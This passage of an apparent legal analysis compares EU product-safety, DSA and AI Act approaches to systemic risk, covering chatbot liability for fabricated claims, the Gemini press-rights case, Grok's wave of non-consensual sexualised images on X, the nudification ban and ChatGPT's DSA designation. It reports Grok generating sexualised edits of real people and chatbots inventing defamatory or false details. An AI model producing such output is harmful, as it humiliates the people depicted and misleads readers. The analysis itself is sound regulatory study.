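| CE mark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recall | Authorities can order it | Authorities can order it | The Commission can request it |

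According to Kutterer, the negotiators intended codes of practice as a stopgap until a standard exists. Model providers therefore have the same responsibility as manufacturers but cannot yet show in the usual way that they have done enough.

The biggest difference is the lack of an intended purpose. An inspector has to know what a product is for before calling it unsafe, because a kitchen knife should be sharp but a toy should not. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the same explanation of how to grow a virus may be appropriate for a vaccine researcher and dangerous to give an attacker. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses recruitment as an example. Software that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its use, whereas the underlying model may already pose systemic risks during training, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

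The lack of certification for frontier models is easier to defend. A laboratory can measure how much force it takes to pull the eye off a toy bear, but the largest trial of novices using AI models couldn't establish whether the models helped or hindered them. A CE mark on a frontier model would suggest a level of assurance that nobody can yet provide. The Code does ask signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases, but those evaluators can't veto a release.

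### Responsibility, ignorance and defects

When a host is involved, the harmful act is normally the user's, whereas a manufacturer's harmful act is putting an unsafe product on the market, even if the buyer's carelessness contributes to the accident. The pathogen case fits neither tradition easily, because the attacker commits a crime that the developer may have tried hard to prevent. Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear energy, where operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the plant's security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when others misuse their systems.

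A host isn't liable for an illegal post it doesn't know about. But ignorance doesn't excuse a platform that never examined its recommender system or a developer that never tested its model for biological risks. In this respect, the two systemic-risk duties are more like each other than like the hosting exemption, because both require companies to look for risks.

The traditions also differ on what counts as a fault. Under product safety law, a toy with a loose battery is defective even if a million others are fine. The DSA instead requires a company to assess and reduce risk across its service, so one illegal post doesn't make a social network defective. Article 55 of the AI Act is closer to the DSA. One dangerous answer from a model doesn't prove a breach if the developer assessed the risk properly and took suitable measures.

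Users can publish posts without approval, and a platform has to assess a new feature in advance only if it is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. A toy manufacturer, by contrast, must finish its conformity assessment before it sells a toy. Signatories to the Code must prepare a report for the AI Office on a model's risks and safeguards before release, but they don't have to wait for the Office's approval. This resembles a manufacturer's own declaration more than a medicine licence, which a company needs before it can sell a drug.

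### One treaty article for both laws

The DSA and the AI Act both have their legal basis in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. Palumbo (2026) notes in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that the AI Act also relies on Article 16, which concerns data protection.

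The EU has no general power to legislate against election falsehoods or bioterrorism. But if 27 countries each wrote their own rules for recommender systems or model testing, companies would find it hard to offer one product across the EU, and Article 114 TFEU allows the EU to prevent that. This helps explain why the Digital Services Act and the AI Act both set uniform rules, and why the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions the "Union market".

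The DSA refers to systemic risks "in the Union" and the AI Act to an impact "on the Union market". Palumbo thinks the two phrases may cover the same risks in practice, because harm to society also affects the market indirectly. This is plausible, and it supports the broad reading of the market clause that Hacker and colleagues prefer.

A shared legal basis in Article 114 doesn't show that the two laws share one concept of systemic risk. The EU has used the same power to regulate toys and cigarettes, which are dangerous for different reasons. Article 114 does limit what the EU can do. In 2000, the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, partly because prohibiting advertisements on items like parasols and ashtrays did not help trade between member states. Within that limit, lawmakers can hold a manufacturer responsible for problems it didn't know about while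 excusing a host in the same position, and the treaty doesn't explain why they chose to do so.

### Whose words are a chatbot's?

When ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, its answer could have fallen into any of three legal categories. If it was someone else's information, OpenAI might have been a host, with no liability until it learned of the error. If it was OpenAI's own speech, OpenAI would have been in the position of a newspaper that printed the accusation. If it was a product's behaviour, the error might have been a defect.

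The AI Act doesn't settle whether a chatbot company can rely on the DSA's hosting exemption. Article 2(5) provides that the Act doesn't affect the DSA's liability rules for intermediaries, so it neither removes the exemption from companies that already qualified nor extends it to others.

Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, argue that a standalone service that creates new content doesn't fit any of the DSA's three liability exemptions. The wording of the DSA supports this view, because the hosting exemption covers information supplied by a user. If a user types only a man's name and the service responds by accusing him of murder, the user didn't supply the accusation. A recital also excludes information that the service itself provides from the exemptions.

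Cases where AI tools edit or summarise existing text are harder. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata mention a debate, which the DSA doesn't address, about built-in platform tools that significantly change a user's post. They also note that Google's AI Overviews, which answer queries with text generated from web pages, blur the boundary with ordinary search. A sensible test would be to ask who supplied the harmful meaning. If a user pastes in a letter accusing a neighbour of theft and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, the user is the source of the accusation. By the same test, the chatbot is the source of the murder story. A search summary that faithfully repeats a website's false claim fits neither case, since the claim comes from neither the user nor the model.

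If the user then posts the chatbot's answer on a social network, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata treat it like any other post. The network may rely on the hosting exemption even if the chatbot's developer can't.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice concerns the related question of whether a chatbot's provider is responsible for how the chatbot uses other people's articles. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, relying on press publishers' right to control the online use of their publications, which is separate from copyright.

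*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the publisher's example. One of its websites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When someone asked Gemini to summarise the article, the chatbot described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also mentioned critics who worried about the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article, and a rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

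At the hearing in March 2026, Google's lawyer told the judges that Gemini "constructs text probabilistically", Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. On this account, the model composes its answers from patterns in language and doesn't retrieve stored passages. This argument helps against a claim of copying, but it would make a hosting defence harder, because a company that says its chatbot composes its own sentences can't easily claim that they are someone else's information.

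*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), dated 3 November, focuses on chatbots that fetch an article from the web and use it in an answer. He considers that this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, according to *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026). Anyone may still use the facts in an article.

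Szpunar also proposes a rule for deciding when such an infringement is the provider's own act. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, it is the provider's own act if either the infringing use is built into the provider's business model or the provider has failed to take suitable measures to prevent it. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) adds that occasional accidents are not decisive. On the facts so far, Szpunar thinks Google has probably not infringed the right, since it seems to have suitable safeguards and the dolphin summary doesn't appear to reuse the article's expression.

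This rule matches neither tradition. Unlike a host, which would be safe until someone complained, Google could be responsible from the first answer if its safeguards were poor. But it wouldn't be responsible for one accidental infringement by a well-designed service, even though a manufacturer can be liable for one faulty item. The closest parallel is Article 34 of the DSA, which also concerns the design of a whole service.

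The rule may not extend beyond this dispute. Szpunar himself writes that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's effects. The Court usually follows opinions like his but doesn't have to, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation in late November. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had urged the Court to be cautious, calling the Hungarian court's request problematic. The publisher's right also doesn't help with the pool Gemini invented. Gemini's fabrications might embarrass the singer, but they make the answer less like the article and so less likely to infringe.

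For false statements about real people, the Russmedia judgment may matter more. Even if a court treated a chatbot's provider as a host, the exemption wouldn't protect it from a GDPR claim. The Norwegian could rely on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, whoever authored the sentence.

### Compensation for defective software

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, extends the third view of a chatbot by treating software as a product. It covers AI systems, including those that run in the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires.

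The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect in complicated technology. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The same presumption applies if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A victim might therefore argue that a model was defective because its developer skipped the evaluation required by Article 55 of the AI Act. Nobody knows yet whether courts will accept Article 55 as this kind of safety rule.

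It is also unclear whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. In 2021, the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information, such as the text of an e-book.

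A court could treat a chatbot that gave the same advice differently, because the chatbot's software would have produced the mistake, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's. The court could reasonably call that a malfunction, much as it would if navigation software directed a driver into a river. The chatbot's provider would reply that the reader's skin reaction came from following the advice in both cases, and that the law shouldn't depend on who or what wrote it. The malfunction argument seems stronger, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude much of the harm that text-based ones can do.

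In the pathogen case, the attacker's crime wouldn't automatically protect the developer, because the directive doesn't reduce a company's liability when a third party also contributed to the damage. But the victims would have to show that the model made a difference. In the earlier example, a model raised an amateur's chance of producing the pathogen from 2 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000. If an amateur then succeeds, the probability that the model was decisive is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, so the victims would have a reasonable case on causation. For an experienced virologist, whose chance rose from 500 to 501 in 1,000, the probability is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%, and the victims would have almost no case.

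Even a successful claim might not recover much money. Kierans and colleagues describe how American law limits liability for nuclear accidents to the insurance available to the industry, which helps victims get paid quickly but does not make the accident any less severe. The damages from an epidemic with 100,000 deaths could also exceed what any developer could pay. Liability can deter a company only up to the value of its assets, which is a good reason to also require safety measures before release.

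Product liability can also apply to platforms. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so the girl with the feed full of diet videos might argue that the app's recommender system is defective software. The company would probably answer that videos are information, and she would struggle, as researchers do, to show that the feed caused her illness. Her argument would still avoid the hosting exemption because it concerns the company's software, not users' posts.

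The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment model because of his ethnicity can't claim under it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but it abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Kierans and colleagues note that the proposal defined a duty of care as a required standard of conduct for avoiding damage to interests that included fundamental rights. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of such a duty had led to the AI system's harmful output.

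Without it, the applicant has to rely on privacy and discrimination law and on national fault rules, which differ between member states. Platform users are in a somewhat better position because Article 54 of the DSA gives them a right to seek compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, including its systemic-risk duties. The AI Act contains no equivalent right.

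## Who answers for synthetic media: the model provider or the platform

A right to compensation helps only after the damage is done. A woman who finds a fake naked picture of herself online would rather nobody had made it, and several companies may have been able to stop it. One trained the image model, another built an app on it, and a third runs the social network where the picture spread, so each can blame the other two. The same problem arises with other synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. In the best-known case so far, however, a single corporate group controlled every stage.

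### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026), X has built Grok into its service since 2024, for instance to generate images and add context to posts. Grok also has a public account on X. If a woman posted a holiday photo, a stranger could ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

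On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

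On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it added restrictions on undressing people and announced that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, an October report on the British regulator Ofcom's investigation, cites findings that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

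The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, separately estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million, produced from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | One AI model found images of women and another judged whether they were sexual; reporters checked a selection | AI-assisted classification of the sample, scaled up to the total |
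| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
| Result | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | About 65%, or 3 million, including about 23,000 images of children |

The gap between 41% and 65% probably comes partly from the different definitions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, so CCDH's main figure has a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points. But the figure for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging age could matter more than either margin.

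Neither estimate measures how many images were illegal. CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits (Particle.news, *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*), so its total would also include an image of a woman who had asked Grok to show her in a swimsuit.

Even so, the scale was unusual. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than single images, so the comparison is rough. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told the New York Times that earlier nudifying tools had never been so easy to use or so closely tied to a large platform. Software that undresses people in photos had existed for years, but X let users apply it to any public photo on its service with a single reply.

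### The Commission's case against X

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the proceedings examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before launching features with a critical impact on those risks. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the provisions at issue as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2).

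The Commission also extended a 2023 investigation to cover X's move to a Grok-based recommender system, as The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reported. Grok could therefore both generate an image and help determine who sees it.

The case was still undecided in early December. RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente sancionador a X por las imágenes sexuales 'deepfake'* reports that officials had called it a priority but set no deadline, and that the Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok through 2026. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two DSA fines so far, €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for Temu in May 2026. X's fine came before the wave of images and concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

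Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

Her argument is strong for Grok's account on X, since its pictures appeared on the platform. It is weaker for the separate app, because a picture that a user makes there and never shares does not pass through X's recommender system, and X could argue that the app is a different product.

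### One picture from model to re-upload

Suppose a stranger asks Grok to undress the woman in the holiday photo. Grok posts the result, X recommends it to other users, and one of them copies it to another social network. The table lists the main duties that apply at each step in December 2026. Most of the AI Act duties did not yet apply when the wave began.

| Stage | Who controls it | Main duty |
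|---|---|---|
| Model | xAI, which develops it | Systemic-risk duties under the AI Act, but only for a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities |
| System | xAI, which offers Grok | Mark output as artificial (AI Act, Article 50(2)) and prevent nudification (Article 5) |
| Account | The stranger who makes the request, and X, which runs Grok's account | Disclose deepfakes (AI Act, Article 50(4)), with an exception for private users |
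| Ranking | X | Assess and reduce systemic risks (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) |
| Viewer | X, which decides how the picture appears | Consider visible labels and a tool for flagging fakes (DSA, Article 35(1)(k)) |
| Re-upload | Another user and another network | The network must act on illegal content once it knows of it, or it may lose the hosting exemption; it has systemic-risk duties only if it is very large |

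Article 50 of the AI Act requires the provider of a generator to mark its output in a way that software can read, such as a pattern hidden in the pixels or a note in the file's metadata. Anyone who uses the generator professionally to make a deepfake must tell people that it is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic.

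Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), but providers of existing generators had until 2 December to add the marks. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the Commission's voluntary code on marking to 10 June and its guidelines on Article 50 to 20 July.

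Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA suggests that platforms prominently mark misleading synthetic images, audio and video, and give users an easy way to flag them. Like the other measures in Article 35, this is compulsory only where it suits the risk. It applies no matter who made the fake or whether they used AI.

The AI Act and the DSA can work together here. If the provider adds a machine-readable mark, the platform's software can detect it and display a label. The AI Act's recitals mention this benefit for the DSA. But a picture can lose its mark or never get one, since a screenshot discards the metadata and someone who runs an open-weight model can switch the mark off. Suppose 80% of synthetic pictures start with a mark, 70% of those marks survive the upload, and the platform detects 90% of the survivors. Only about half the pictures would then get a label (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 50.4%), and viewers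 who are used to labels might trust the unlabelled half more.

A label can stop a voter from believing a fake speech, but it does little for a woman shown in a fake nude, which can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### The ban on nudification tools

After the outrage over Grok, EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to ban AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and has applied since 2 December. It covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

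A provider can breach the ban by offering a system intended for making such material, as nudifier sites do, or by offering a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material because it lacks adequate safeguards. Grok would belong in the second group.

The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. One fake nude therefore doesn't prove a breach, but a provider that ignores reports of such images will struggle to defend itself.

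The EU's ban would still have missed many of the Grok images. It excludes realistic pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, such as an ordinary bikini picture of an adult. Both estimates included, or may have included, such pictures, so it is unclear how many of the three million images the ban would have covered.

The ban may also miss many of the people who request the images. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* describes it as covering anyone who uses the apps for this purpose. But the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) describes the rule on use as applying to deployers, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. On that reading, the ban would not cover a teenager at home who uses an app to make a nude image of a classmate. Criminal law may still apply, since a 2024 directive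 on violence against women requires member states to have laws by June 2027 that punish people who make and publish certain sexual deepfakes.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, companies that breach the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. That is more than the maximum fine for breaching the systemic-risk duties in either law. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court.

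*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites mostly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. In a test of ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person, none rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

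This test suggests that the checkboxes were the main safeguard. It can't prove that the sites broke the law, because an AI-generated picture does not show an identifiable person. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either to see how the sites process photos or to have a legal way to test the sites with real pictures that people have donated.

The Commission also used the DSA to question services that lead people to the tools. On 2 December it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they assess and prevent the spread of nudification apps. An app store can remove an app before anyone uses it to make a picture, though neither the app stores nor Google Search hosts the pictures as a social network does. Mantzarlis also found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the sites.

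### Why the image model usually escapes

None of these rules depends on the AI Act's chapter on systemic risk. Yet Hacker and colleagues call Grok's intimate images on X a "nearly perfect example" of systemic risk from combining a model with a platform. Most image models fall outside the chapter because they are not advanced enough.

A text-to-image model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations would meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. But that is only one-twentieth of the computation at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, so the model's provider would have systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

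Even then, the developer might not have to assess nudification. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the app DeepNude was already generating fake nudes from photos of women in 2019. Newer models make more realistic images, which might increase the risk, but cruder fakes can also seriously harm a student. Even if "specific" covers existing risks that high-impact capabilities make greater, a developer could reasonably argue that those capabilities add too little to this one.

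Grok's language model may also be advanced enough for the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, so xAI may have to assess whether it helps with cyberattacks. Grok's pictures are harder to fit into the Act's definition of systemic risk, because a weaker image model built into X in the same way could have done similar damage. Under the DSA, the same pictures raise systemic risks of illegal content and gender-based violence, however advanced the model is.

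### Would existing law have been enough?

Vergnolle asks whether Europe should vigorously enforce its existing rules instead of adding new ones. If X had assessed the feature before launching it in December 2025, a tester could have found the problem in an afternoon by trying a few photos. X restricted the feature about two weeks after launch, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

The DSA also covers more of the Grok images than the ban does. A bikini picture can be part of a campaign to humiliate a woman, and Article 34 lets the Commission consider the picture's effect on gender-based violence even if it shows no intimate parts. Vergnolle adds that Grok's makers deliberately removed its guardrails or left them out. A new prohibition would not by itself make a company build guardrails or make a regulator act faster.

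Supporters of the ban can reply that the DSA doesn't reach many of the toolmakers. The ten most-visited nudifier sites together received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Even if every visit came from a different person, the total would be far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million users. A site that returns a picture only to the person who uploaded the photo may not be an online platform, because it shows nothing to the public. Even perfect enforcement of Articles 34 and 35 would not affect such a site. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told The Journal that the ban stops the abuse "at source".

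Toolmakers were already subject to the GDPR before December, because a photo of a recognisable person is personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has opened an inquiry into the Grok images. But a privacy regulator generally has to examine how a company handled people's data, whereas the ban lets an authority act because there was no adequate safeguard against a foreseeable danger.

The argument for enforcement is therefore convincing for X, where timely enforcement of the DSA would probably have prevented much of the public wave. It is unconvincing for the nudifier sites, because enforcement would have done little about pictures that people made privately with other tools and sent to a class chat.

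### Three ways to divide responsibility

Lawmakers could hold responsible whichever company can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made influential in accident law. They could instead choose whichever company profits from the feature or controls it, or hold the model provider and the platform jointly responsible. The table applies each rule to Grok, to an open-weight model whose output appears on an unrelated platform, and to a lawful satirical deepfake of a politician.

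| Case | Cheapest prevention | Profit or control | Joint responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on X | xAI, by blocking the request | The group behind Grok and X | The same group, so little changes |
| Open-weight model, unrelated platform | Usually the app built on the model, otherwise the platform | The app for making the picture, the platform for promoting it | Developer, app and platform, though the developer can do little after release |
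| Lawful satire | Nobody should prevent it, but the generator can mark it cheaply | The satirist for the video, the platform for its ranking | A danger that both companies block too much |

Suppose a filter in an image generator costs €1 million a year and stops 90,000 of 100,000 harmful pictures, at a cost of about €11 each. A platform might have to spend €3 million, or about €33 per picture, to find and remove the same number, and people would already have seen many of them. The cheapest-prevention rule would make the generator's provider responsible. This is the right result for Grok, because blocking a request is easier than tracking down every copy of the picture.

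If the model's weights are public, the developer might spend the same €1 million on training the model to refuse, but this may prevent only 5,000 pictures, at €200 each, if users remove the refusals. The platform would then be the cheaper choice. But it can remove pictures only from its own service, and someone who sends a fake nude by private message may never use that service.

An app built on the open model is often in a better position than either. Mantzarlis found at least two nudifier sites that sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each site receives the photo and the request before it returns a picture. But a site whose whole business is undressing people can't filter effectively without losing most of its customers, so a rule based only on cost might absurdly excuse it. Profit and control are better tests here, because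 the site runs the feature and earns money from it.

Assigning responsibility by profit alone would go too far. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, but a company that earns a few euros from a site's traffic doesn't necessarily know what the site does. For Grok, either profit or control would make the same group responsible. X's head of product reported record engagement in early January, although he didn't mention the images. The first restriction left the feature available to people who paid.

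A platform unrelated to the model provider should also answer for what it promotes, because it controls the promotion. In preliminary findings described by Infokava, the Commission accuses Meta of underestimating scam advertisements, including AI-made videos of celebrities who appear to recommend investments. The Commission doesn't need to know which model made each video, because Meta runs the advertising system that shows it. Meta rejects the findings and says it has removed more than 159 million scam advertisements since last year, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

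Making both companies responsible can provide more protection than relying on either alone. If the generator stops 90% of harmful pictures and the platform catches 80% of the rest, only 2% get through, but the platform may catch fewer if the two tend to miss the same pictures. If the law doesn't specify what each company must do, each may leave the work to the other. It would also be unfair to hold the developer of an open model responsible for later misuse it couldn't prevent. A fairer rule would require precautions before release, such as removing sexual images from the training data. The ban applies to AI systems, so it is unclear whether it covers a developer that publishes only a model's weights, although the recitals mention open-source releases.

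Satire is a good test of whether a rule goes too far. Suppose a comedian publishes an AI-made video of a finance minister singing about his tax cuts. The video is lawful, so there is no harm to prevent. The comedian must disclose that it is a deepfake, but Article 50(4) allows satirists to do this in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a line in the closing credits. If the generator wrongly refuses 20% of such requests and the platform wrongly removes 10% of the remaining videos, together they block 28% of lawful satire. Fear of joint liability would raise both error rates.

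The most convincing solution makes each company responsible for the stage it controls and requires it to block only unlawful material. EU law already comes fairly close. The generator's provider marks the comedian's video, the comedian discloses that it is artificial, and the platform considers whether it needs to add its own label. If someone then cuts out ten seconds, drops the credits and posts the clip as a real speech on the eve of an election, the generator's provider can do nothing more, but the platform can still read the mark, restore the label and stop recommending the clip.

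## When one product falls under both laws

For synthetic media, the law can make each company responsible for the stage it controls. Responsibility for ChatGPT is harder to divide because OpenAI trains the models, runs the application and decides when it searches the web. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act as the developer of the underlying models, so ChatGPT now faces two systemic-risk assessments.

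### Search engine or chatbot?

OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026, as Search Engine Journal notes, which is three and a half times the DSA's threshold. It was harder to determine whether ChatGPT fit the DSA's definition of a search engine, because it writes an answer instead of returning a list of links and often answers without searching.

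Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for a functional interpretation, under which the form of the answer doesn't matter. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this, as it allows for a chatbot to provide a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission took the same view, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web.

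ChatGPT could have been classified differently. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposes treating it as a mixture of search engine and online platform, partly because it offers custom applications. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT, like Grok, had been part of a social network (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*).

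The choice of label also matters for liability, because every online platform is by definition a host, and hosts have an exemption that covers only information supplied by users. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI a liability shield. This overstates the effect, since ChatGPT composes its own answers, but the label would have made it easier for OpenAI to argue that it was exempt.

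It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the conversational part. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who worked on the DSA, shares this worry and told Politico that the chatbot poses risks that the strictest duties don't cover, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač* (2026).

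Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it to the decision on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging service. That comparison may favour Stan's reading, since it shows that the duties can apply to one part of an app. But ChatGPT differs from Snapchat's messaging service because OpenAI's model, not another user, writes half of every conversation.

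Suppose someone asks ChatGPT when the polls close. If the application searches the web, the answer clearly comes from a search engine. If the model answers from memory, the answer appears in the same window and may be outdated, but on Stan's reading the designation doesn't cover it. OpenAI could then reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often, even if its answers became less accurate.

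Article 34 offers a way to avoid this result, because it requires a company to assess its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. Even if that argument fails, they expect the assessment to cover the model, whose training data and choice of sources affect the information people receive. They are probably right about the model. When ChatGPT searches, the model interprets the question and writes the answer, so nobody could assess the search function without also assessing the model. But this doesn't settle whether OpenAI must examine a long private conversation in which ChatGPT never searches.

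### The presumption in Recital 118

Recital 118 of the AI Act, which Hacker and colleagues quote, covers AI models embedded in designated services. The DSA's risk-management rules apply to these models, and the "corresponding obligations" of the AI Act count as fulfilled unless significant systemic risks outside the DSA "emerge and are identified" in the model. For example, if OpenAI has already assessed and reduced false answers about elections under the DSA, it need not repeat that work under the AI Act.

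The presumption covers only "corresponding" obligations, and Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA correspond mainly to the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and mitigate risks. They contain nothing like the duties to protect a model's weights from theft and to report serious incidents, so OpenAI would still have to meet both. The presumption also applies only to models inside designated services. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on an OpenAI model, an assessment of ChatGPT provides little information about that assistant.

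This presumption has limited legal force too, because it appears only in a recital, whereas the presumption for companies that follow recognised standards is in Article 55 itself. It also has no basis until OpenAI completes its first DSA assessment.

A broad reading of Recital 118 would be circular. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it helps amateurs with a pathogen. If the presumption excused OpenAI from testing, the risk that would end it might go unidentified. The better reading is that the duty to evaluate the model always remains, because the DSA has no corresponding requirement for adversarial testing.

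A broad reading could also reduce the assessment a model needs as its service gains users. A model inside a search engine with 40 million users would need the full AI Act assessment, but the same model might need less once the service passed 45 million users and the Commission designated it. Lawmakers probably did not want less scrutiny of a model's dangerous capabilities just because more people could use them.

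### Who supervises ChatGPT

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed who enforces the AI Act for products like ChatGPT. The new Article 75(1), which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two categories of AI systems: those whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those that "constitute" a designated platform or search engine or "are integrated into" one. ChatGPT appears to fall into both categories.

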